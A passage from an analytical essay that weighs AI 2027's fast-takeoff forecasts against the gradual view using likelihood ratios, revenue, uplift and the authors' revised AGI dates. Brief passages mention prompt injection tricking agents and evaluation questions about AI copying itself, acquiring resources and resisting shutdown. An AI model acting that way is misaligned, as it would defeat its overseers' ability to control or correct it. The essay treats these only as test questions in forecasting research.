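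Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum possible skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misread them. They define human ability as what people can do with training, data and tools, including AI, so its limit rises as the tools improve.

The forecasting prediction is harder to refute if the human team may consult the model it is competing against, because the team can then copy the model's forecasts and never fall far behind. The phrase "simple automated tools" suggests a stricter test, in which the team has polling averages and spreadsheets but not the rival model. Both sides would have to answer the same geopolitical questions at the same time. A model that outperformed untrained volunteers, or did well at forecasting share prices, would not refute the prediction.

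The test would also need many questions. Suppose AI's average Brier score is better by 0.01, and the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is also 0.01, so the lead could easily be luck. The lead reaches twice the standard error only after 400 questions. Elections are rarely independent, since the same polling error can affect several. Until a comparison meets these conditions, the forecasting prediction has a ratio of about 1.

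A more direct result on persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. They found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Champions and canvassers are certainly trained humans, and a nearly threefold difference is meaningful.

It is unclear whether these results meet the condition "against their own self-interest". Changing someone's opinion in a debate need not harm them. Earlier research has the same limitation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, for example, compared how far people agreed with a proposition before and after a debate. A donation is closer to the wording because the donor gives up money, but many donors are glad to have given, and a canvasser who persuades someone to support a good cause hasn't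 necessarily harmed them. A clearer test would compare AI with practised fraudsters at getting people to hand over savings they need, but no ethics committee would approve it without heavy safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that they had teams in mind, and that a champion or canvasser working alone is a weaker opponent.

The gradual view also doesn't depend much on this prediction. Someone could accept that AI is superb at persuasion and still expect hospitals and ministries to take decades to reorganise around it. Suppose the donation result had a probability of 0.7 on the fast view, and the prediction about persuasion has an 80% chance of being true on the gradual view. If the prediction is true, assume the result has a probability of 0.3 if donations count as acting against self-interest and 0.6 if they mostly don't. If the prediction is false, assume the probability is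 0.7, as on the fast view. The result's overall probability on the gradual view is then 0.38 or 0.62, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 or 1.1 in favour of the fast view.

### A personal assistant that works out of the box

Cotra asked Narayanan how he would react if, in 2025 or 2026, there were a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for him to want to use it. He called that "a big shift" and said it would significantly change his evaluation. Developers would have had to overcome about half a dozen barriers within a year or two, including unreliability, cost, and prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions.

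Narayanan argued that tools that research a question and write a report had proved more useful than agents that shop because a flawed report is easier to fix than a wrong purchase. Cotra suspected that reliability might improve all at once, when AI became as good as people at noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Narayanan conceded that the reliability gap did not logically have to close slowly, but he thought it most likely would.

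By late 2026, AI had probably not met the condition. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that OpenAI advertised its July 2025 agent with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. But such agents found few users, and agents still failed most of the job tasks on the Berkeley benchmark. The condition depends partly on what Narayanan would want to use, and in July 2026 he was still defending his framework.

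This failure is only weak evidence against the fast view. AI 2027 had expected slow uptake in 2025, and Cotra told Narayanan that companies might not bother to build a great assistant. She feared they would concentrate on AI research, because the assistant would be much easier to build afterwards. If the fast view gave a working assistant by the end of 2026 a probability between 5% and 20%, and the gradual view gave it 2%, then its absence was between about 0.8 and 0.97 times as likely under the fast view as under the gradual view. Its arrival would have been 2.5 to 10 times as likely under the fast view.

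Narayanan named other results that would impress him, some of them easier to test. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also be impressed if a company developed a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in the laboratory. That would count against his claim that AI has to learn these things slowly, inside real organisations.

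### Revenue and breadth of adoption

AI 2027 forecast that OpenBrain's revenue would reach $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 and $55 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the forecast. By spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of around $60 billion a year, and Kokotajlo thought revenue was ahead of the scenario. Company valuations were behind the scenario in 2025 but had roughly caught up.

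Narayanan and Kapoor didn't forecast revenue. They place their expectations for AI's effect on work at the more aggressive end of what economists expect, so rapid sales growth doesn't contradict them outright. But growth this fast is less likely if organisations take decades to adapt, as they argue. Even the AI enthusiasts who answered the AI Digest survey expected only about half of the actual revenue for 2025.

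Revenue can grow much faster than the number of customers, and the gradual view is mainly about how widely AI spreads. If a company goes from 10 million customers to 12 million and each spends five times as much, its revenue grows sixfold but its customers increase by only 20%. Something like this happened with the agents of 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September, after its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months, but agents for everyday errands did not spread in the same way. By February 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, which is remarkable for a single product but still a small share.

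AI companies have also begun to do the slow work that the gradual view predicts. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that the companies are reluctantly accepting that better models alone are not enough to win customers.

Supporters of the fast view can answer that billions of dollars in sales are stronger evidence than anecdotes about firms that struggle to use AI in their work, since some customers are evidently managing it. They can add that the scenario requires AI to transform AI research, not farming. Yet the same revenue, $60 billion a year, seems low given AI's benchmark scores, since businesses would presumably pay far more for AI that could do everything those scores suggest.

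Revenue at or above the scenario's path might have had a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 on the fast view and 0.25 to 0.4 on the gradual view, which gives a fast-to-gradual ratio of about 1.25 to 2.4. Given that revenue, narrow adoption might have had a probability of 0.6 to 0.8 on the fast view and 0.9 on the gradual view, a ratio of 0.67 to 0.89. Multiplying the two ratios gives a range of about 0.8 to 2.1. The revenue result fits the original wording of its forecast better than any other item here, because AI 2027 stated the forecast in dollars and dates.

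### An organised search for tests

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran a longer search for near-term tests in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on evidence that both sides accept. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

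The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. They read, argued online and met on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that AI risk received after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

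Participants also proposed questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030, and estimated how each answer would change their minds. One of the best questions for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant was 22.7 percentage points apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives an expected gap of 21.48 points after this question resolves, a reduction of about 5%.

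Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own experts would change their minds about AI risk. For the concerned group, these were respected alignment researchers; for the sceptics, they were superforecasters. The median person in either group would have learned nothing about the risk of catastrophe from whether American economic growth averaged above 4% from 2023 to 2030.

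Shared predictions are poor tests, as a question about AI's ability to code shows. The concerned group put the chance of a positive answer at 65% and the sceptics put it at 70%. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe was 0.12% whatever the answer.

The effect is small partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because the possible later estimates have to average out to the present one. FRI also notes that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The researchers didn't ask how participants would react to several surprises at once, which might move them much more.

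The result doesn't apply directly to the dispute between the fast and gradual views. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, so they disagreed mostly about danger. Their estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future are closer to the present dispute. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The participants didn't estimate how the answers to the near-term questions would affect those dates.

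Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) in *Risk Analysis*. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and FRI explicitly leaves open how much the group that does better on them should then be trusted about 2100.

### Agreeing on likelihoods before the outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests can settle much. They argue that a worldview includes its own vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence, and they point out that the two sides disagree even about things anyone can observe now, such as how quickly people are adopting AI. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that differences in interpretation may also have affected their participants' answers. They imagine a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI might take a yes to mean a system defying powerful governments, while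 someone who doesn't might picture a harmless case that only technically met the definition.

Consciousness researchers have had a related problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports one experiment from an adversarial collaboration between rival theories. A theory that an experiment doesn't test directly may need extra assumptions to predict the result, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Tests for which every theory makes a prediction can also have little bearing on the theories' central claims. The gradual view has the same problem with uplift and revenue, because Narayanan and Kapoor's theory starts from how organisations adopt AI.

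But two people can explain an outcome differently and still agree in advance on how probable it is under each view. They would have to settle the exact wording, who judges the result, and what happens if the measurement fails. METR's second trial shows why the last point matters. Suppose the two sides agreed that an independent group would measure AI R&D uplift at a leading company by the middle of 2027, and wrote down these probabilities:

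| Result | Fast view | Gradual view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift below 1.5 | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Uplift from 1.5 to 3 | 35% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Uplift above 3 | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| No usable measurement | 20% | 20% | 1 |

If the uplift is above 3, someone who began with 80% credence in the fast view should move to 95%, and someone who began with 20% should move to 56%. If it is below 1.5, they should move to 62% and 9% respectively. They would still disagree in both cases, and neither would have to adopt the other's explanation. If the gradual side insisted on a 15% probability of an uplift above 3, and lowered its other figures to match, the ratio for that result would be 1.7 instead of 5, and a reader could use the two numbers as a range.

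The FRI forecasts suggest that the two sides can sometimes reach this sort of agreement. On a question labelled "AI writes AI", the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was about 21% if the answer was no and 30% if it was yes. The sceptics' medians were 0.10% and 0.21%. A yes instead of a no would therefore multiply the concerned group's odds of catastrophe by about 1.6 and the sceptics' by about 2.1. The groups' starting odds differed by a factor of hundreds, yet they roughly agreed on the strength of this evidence. The comparison is rough because these are medians, which may come from different people. On the question about self-copying AI, the same calculation gives about 1.1 for the concerned group and 10 for the sceptics, so they would have had to negotiate over that question.

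Two sides can agree on a test and still not change their minds afterwards. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, asking whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Readers who belong to neither side can still use the numbers that both sides wrote down.

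Narayanan would rather judge whole worldviews against a set of indicators than ask narrow yes-or-no questions. The two methods are compatible, because people can also assign probabilities to a panel's verdict on the worldviews. They would have to choose the panel beforehand, since its members would rely on their own causal models.

### Ranges for the results so far

Nobody agreed on likelihoods in advance for the results of 2025 and 2026, so these ranges rest on the illustrative probabilities given above.

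| Result | Fit with the original wording | Ratio | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D uplift is probably below AI 2027's path but rising | Poor | 0.7 to 1.3 | Unclear |
| AI out-persuades champions and canvassers | Partial | 1.1 to 1.8 | Fast view |
| AI against trained teams at geopolitical forecasting | Awaits a matching test | About 1 | Neither |
| No general-purpose assistant that works out of the box | Good, but partly one man's judgement | 0.8 to 0.97 | Gradual view, slightly |
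| Revenue at or above AI 2027's path | Good | 1.25 to 2.4 | Fast view |
| Narrow adoption despite that revenue | Partial | 0.67 to 0.89 | Gradual view |

Coding agents account for much of both the rise in uplift and the growth in revenue, so multiplying the ratios for both would count the same success twice. If the uplift row includes only the shortfall, with a ratio of 0.67 to 0.89, the low ends of the ranges multiply to about 0.5 and the high ends to about 3.3. A reader who began with 20% credence in the fast view would end between 11% and 45%. A ratio of about 1.3, the middle of the range, would raise her credence to 24%.

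## The AI 2027 authors' score and their revised dates

The AI 2027 authors have graded their own scenario twice and changed their forecast dates many times. Supporters cite the grades as evidence of a good forecasting record, while critics point to the changed dates. Both arguments depend on details that the headline figures leave out, such as which predictions were averaged and which milestone each date refers to.

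### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade AI 2027 with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, so the multiplier for its valuation is about a third.

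In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall multiplier at roughly 65%. They had sorted 15 quantitative predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher largely because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which gives them almost half the weight in a direct average, and most of those seven were on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly prefer the categories, even though this lowers their own score, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

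The AI 2027 authors report two very different multipliers for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of coding task that a model completes four times out of five. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. It grew at 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had shared at the time, which contained an error. The 1.04 better measures what their model implied, but most readers in 2025 saw the graph and never ran the model, so the 0.66 should also be part of the public record.

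The blog Second Thoughts objected that AI R&D uplift, the measure closest to the scenario's central mechanism, stood at only 17% of the predicted pace. It argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. An AI 2027 author replied that revenue, graded at 80%, had since overtaken the prediction. The reply is correct about revenue but doesn't answer the point about uplift. Much of the uplift shortfall came from the authors' lower estimate of where uplift had started. A pace multiplier handles that badly, because a lower starting point increases the distance left to cover without changing the speed of progress.

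By August 2026 the multiplier had risen to between 70% and 90%, but the AI Futures Project had also changed what it measured. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and it estimated uplift separately for public and internal models. Dropping old predictions makes sense for forecasting because they are a poor guide to current speed, but it also removed one of the scenario's worst misses. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%. The dropped predictions about computing power, though, had probably been raising the average. Nobody can tell how much of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress without a grade for the same predictions on both dates.

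The evidence on uplift changed again in November. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark index, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

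Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The 1.7 covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, whereas the scenario's uplift of 1.9 for the end of 2026 covers only software research, so the two figures aren't comparable. If software research accounted for half of progress, it would have to run 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

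Naam reached the opposite conclusion the same month. He found that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. The gap was also widening. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published any in enough detail. Most tests in METR's index have clear goals and answers that a machine can check, and Naam argues that such tests make AI look more capable than it is. So by late 2026, AI progress was either ahead of the scenario or well behind it, depending on whether a grader trusted benchmark scores at one company or task records at another.

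### From a pace to a date

AI 2027 depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. The authors divide those month counts by the multiplier to get new, later dates.

| Pace | Origin of the figure | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | January 2030 |
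| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions, February | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Using the highest February average instead of the lowest changes the projected date for automated coding by eleven months and the date for superintelligence by a year and a half. These differences are large for anyone planning for 2027 but very small compared with the decades that separate the fast and gradual views. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in future, so they moved the period from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

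The calculation assumes that events are following the AI 2027 scenario, only more slowly. If so, every category should have about the same multiplier. But in early 2026, computing power was mostly on pace, revenue was close to the prediction, and uplift was at 17%. Some of that spread is measurement error, but it is too wide to ignore. A world with plenty of revenue and little uplift differs from the one AI 2027 describes, and is arguably closer to the gradual view.

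More importantly, the multiplier comes from the part of the scenario that extends existing trends, but the calculation applies it to the feedback loop that starts in 2027. A reader could accept a pace of 75%, agree that coding will be automated in August 2027, and still put superintelligence in the 2040s because she thinks each improvement in AI will make the next one harder to find. Her view would be consistent with the grades for 2025 and 2026. The authors were cautious too, guessing that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

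The grade has also had little effect on their forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo calculated that a 75% pace would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 and a 60% pace in early 2028. He then moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the 75% result.

### The dates and what they refer to

The AI Futures Project has reconstructed its two main forecasters' median dates for AGI back to 2018 and 2021.

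| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication of AI 2027) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
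| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 in late 2022, when he joined OpenAI, and remained 2027 until January 2025. The oldest entries are rough. The 2070 date is a guess based on his estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the 2030 date from November 2020 referred to a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. The April 2026 entries apply the shift of about a year and a half that the forecasters announced for TED-AI.

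In 2026 the group began to emphasise earlier milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
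| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Not stated |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. In November, the authors gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In October, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* that Kokotajlo gave superintelligence, a later milestone, about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029.

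Comparing dates in these tables can mislead if they refer to different milestones. The April 2025 forecast of 2028 was for AGI, while the November 2026 forecast of 2027 was for SAR, an easier milestone, so these two dates alone don't show a return to the original date. For TED-AI, the November range is consistent with a median either before or after the end of 2027.

### How newspapers turned three years into seven

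Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when AI 2027 appeared and December 2030 in January 2026. That month, several newspapers mistakenly reported that he had greatly delayed his forecast. Voss (2026) repeated the mistake in October in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, writing that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo hadn't given a median as late as 2034 since early 2020.

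As the AI Futures Project complained, the January reports compared the old modal year, 2027, with a date from its updated model with every input set to its median value. Running a model once with median inputs can give a different date from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs, so the newer date isn't quite a median either. The website also used Lifland's inputs by default, but reporters attributed the result to Kokotajlo.

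The changes are much smaller when medians are compared with medians and modes with modes. Kokotajlo's median moved by two to three years. Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that he and Kokotajlo both still considered the most likely year for AGI to be around 2028 or 2029, so the mode had moved by only a year or two. The median can move while the mode barely changes, because adding probability to the 2040s makes the median later without making any year in that decade the most likely.

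The authors share some of the blame because they put 2027 in the title and, as they admit, didn't prominently display their old medians or their new mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained on publication that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The authors kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying.

### Why a median date drifts later

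Even in the correct figures, Kokotajlo's median moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. These moves don't by themselves show bad forecasting. A good forecaster's possible later estimates of the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2027, should average out to her present estimate, but a median date doesn't have to follow this rule.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year until it does. She never changes this estimate, and AGI doesn't arrive.

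| Start of year | Median date | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Early 2028 | 49% |
| 2026 | Early 2029 | 36% |
| 2027 | Early 2030 | 20% |

Her median moves a year later every year, although she has learned nothing that changes her view of how AI works. Her probability for the end of 2027 also falls, but she couldn't have predicted that fall at the start of 2025. There was then a 20% chance that AGI would arrive during the year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 80% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower the probability to 36%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 36%, or about 49%, the same as her starting probability. Nobody publishes a median date after the event has happened, so people who watch the median see only the cases where it hasn't.

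The passage of time explains only part of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later. With a constant yearly chance of AGI, it would have moved by only the nine months that had passed. The remaining year and three quarters must have come from new evidence, a new model or a change of mind.

Time passing without the predicted event pushes a forecast later, so a move to an earlier date is more informative. Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026, and whatever moved it earlier also had to offset the effect of three months without an Automated Coder.

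The time remaining until his forecast date for AGI has also varied, contrary to the old joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. It was almost ten years in November 2020, about two and a half in January 2025, about five in January 2026, and about three that April.

### Comparing movement with what the forecaster learned

A forecaster who often changes a probability may be learning quickly or just reacting to noise. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test that can distinguish the two by comparing the amount of movement in the probability with the amount of uncertainty that movement removes.

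Call the probability before some news p and the probability after it q. Movement is the square of the change, (q − p)². Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the average of the possible values of q is p, and two short calculations follow from that:

1. The average movement is the average of q² − 2pq + p². Since q averages p, this equals the average of q² minus p².
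2. The average fall in uncertainty is p − p² minus the average of q − q². Since q averages p, this also equals the average of q² minus p².

So over many forecasts, total movement should roughly equal the total fall in uncertainty. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50% and then to 20% again has a movement of 0.27, but her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If that three-to-one ratio were typical of many forecasts, it would indicate that she overreacts.

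The test can be applied roughly to Kokotajlo's forecasts of AGI by the end of 2027. His median of 2027 in January 2025 implied a probability of about 50%. In early 2026, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave it about 20%. By November 2026, the AI 2027 forecasters' figures ranged from 35% to 65%. If Kokotajlo's was in that range, his movement so far is between 0.11 and 0.29, while his uncertainty has fallen by at most about 0.02.

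The question is still open, and most of the uncertainty will disappear only when it closes, so this result may be less damning than it looks. If he was at 35% in November and AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, movement will end at 0.24 and the fall in uncertainty at 0.25, almost a perfect match. If he was at 65% and it doesn't arrive, movement will be nearly three times the fall. One question isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster is volatile or unlucky. The test would need dozens of fixed questions with dated probabilities, but the AI Futures Project has mostly published median dates.

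A reader asked whether the AI Futures Project's uncertainty about the Automated Coder's date should shrink over the next year. One of the project's authors replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". The author added that the uncertainty could still grow if progress turned out slow, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### Events, models and excuses

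The revisions have at least three possible explanations. The forecasters may be responding to evidence or protecting a failing claim, or their models may be unstable. The reasons given for the revisions help distinguish between these explanations.

| Revision | Change | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | AGI 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work, after gains from larger training runs had slowed |
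| Lifland, July 2025 | AGI 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI was slowing some developers down |
| Kokotajlo, August 2025 | AGI 2028 to end of 2029 | No unusually fast progress in 2025 |
| Lifland, November 2025 | AGI 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| Both, April 2026 | Automated Coder about 1.5 years earlier | New models' results, a revised METR test suite, changed inputs |
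| All, November 2026 | SAR to 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

Kokotajlo clearly revised his dates in August 2025 in response to events, which is odd because progress that year was faster than the historical average. He broadly agreed with Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Ryan Greenblatt had thought models might be able to do eight-hour software tasks by then if companies greatly scaled up a type of training that rewards successful results. The length of tasks models could do doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but there was no large jump. In the copy on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt lowers his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 but thinks one could reasonably argue that the same evidence should raise the chance for 2033. Steady, fast progress makes a breakthrough next year less likely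 and suggests that the trend will continue.

In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, three newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Mostly in response to these results, the forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This second change was a judgement that no measurement required, and he made it because he was impressed by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6.

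Lifland's median date moved four years later between April and November 2025. At least two of those years came from a new model, and some of the other two came from correcting the old one, so events may account for less than half of the delay.

The old model's best-known critic, a blogger called titotal, argued that its central assumption had very little empirical support. The model allowed for superexponential growth in time horizons, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 6/0.1, or 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years. This takes ten years if each doubling takes 5% less time, and three years and four months if each takes 15% less. A handful of noisy data points isn't enough to tell 5% from 15%.

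Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. One was that the graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical path. They disagreed that the mistakes undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and thought an imperfect model with visible assumptions was better than none. Lifland first wrote that the criticisms wouldn't significantly change their medians, then edited his reply to say that they might. He has credited an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, with leading him to other problems in the model.

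Lifland defends superexponential growth by arguing that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. This is a good reason to think the trend will bend upwards eventually, but it gives little indication of when. His newer model puts about a 90% chance on superexponential growth, compared with 45% in the original, and he told AXRP that changing the strength of that growth can still affect the dates a lot. He set the strength largely by asking himself how much harder some tasks are than others, without checking what date his answers implied. That protects against choosing a convenient answer, but the result is still mostly his intuition.

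In August, three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple version before he set his uplift inputs.

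Then in November the model failed conspicuously. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, it had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by that month. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. They kept the model but discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate, and the remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for SAR. When they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

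A result that surprises a fast-view forecaster can still favour the fast view. Suppose, for illustration, that a real speed-up of 1.7 had a probability of 4% on the fast view and 1% on the gradual view. If METR's estimate were certainly right, the likelihood ratio would be 4 in favour of the fast view. If METR also had a 5% chance of reporting such a speed-up by mistake when there was none, the probability of the report would be about 8.8% on the fast view and 6% on the gradual view, and the ratio would be only about 1.5. The possibility of error deserves some weight because METR called the 80% share a guess and because, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A reader who accepts the report would also have to stop counting the shortfall in uplift suggested by earlier measurements as slight evidence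 against the fast view.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi argues that the forecasters updated too late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months and nobody should have needed METR to confirm it. He agrees with the direction of the change but puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The dates give his complaint some support. All three of the group's revisions in 2026 moved the median earlier, whereas a median naturally drifts later as time passes without the event. Forecasters who repeatedly revise in one direction may be responding too little to each piece of news. But three revisions are too few to prove this, and waiting for an outside check on companies that sell AI is defensible.

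The least charitable explanation is that the forecasters are rescuing a failed claim. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found that many of those who had been wrong said they were wrong only about the timing. The pace multiplier makes this excuse easy, because forecasters can use it to describe almost any shortfall as the right scenario unfolding slowly. Their procedure does let them conclude that events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they have set no threshold for deciding this. They also still hold that AGI and superintelligence will be built eventually and might be built soon, and no revision of a date can count against that.

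The dates fit this explanation poorly. Someone protecting a failed claim would keep postponing the deadline, but in 2026 the forecasters moved theirs closer three times and ended with a forecast that anyone can check within fourteen months. Early dates could help their campaign for a pause in AI development, but that was also true in 2025, when they published later ones. They also credited a critic for some of the corrections.

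Most of the 2026 revisions were responses to events, while much of Lifland's movement in 2025 came from unstable modelling. Either way, anyone who relies on a single published median should expect the next one to differ by several years. Lifland's AGI median moved four years in seven months in 2025, and his SAR median moved about three years in under three months in 2026. Other careful forecasters also have trouble keeping their estimates stable. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster who had placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland soon corrected the comparison and said his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

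### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

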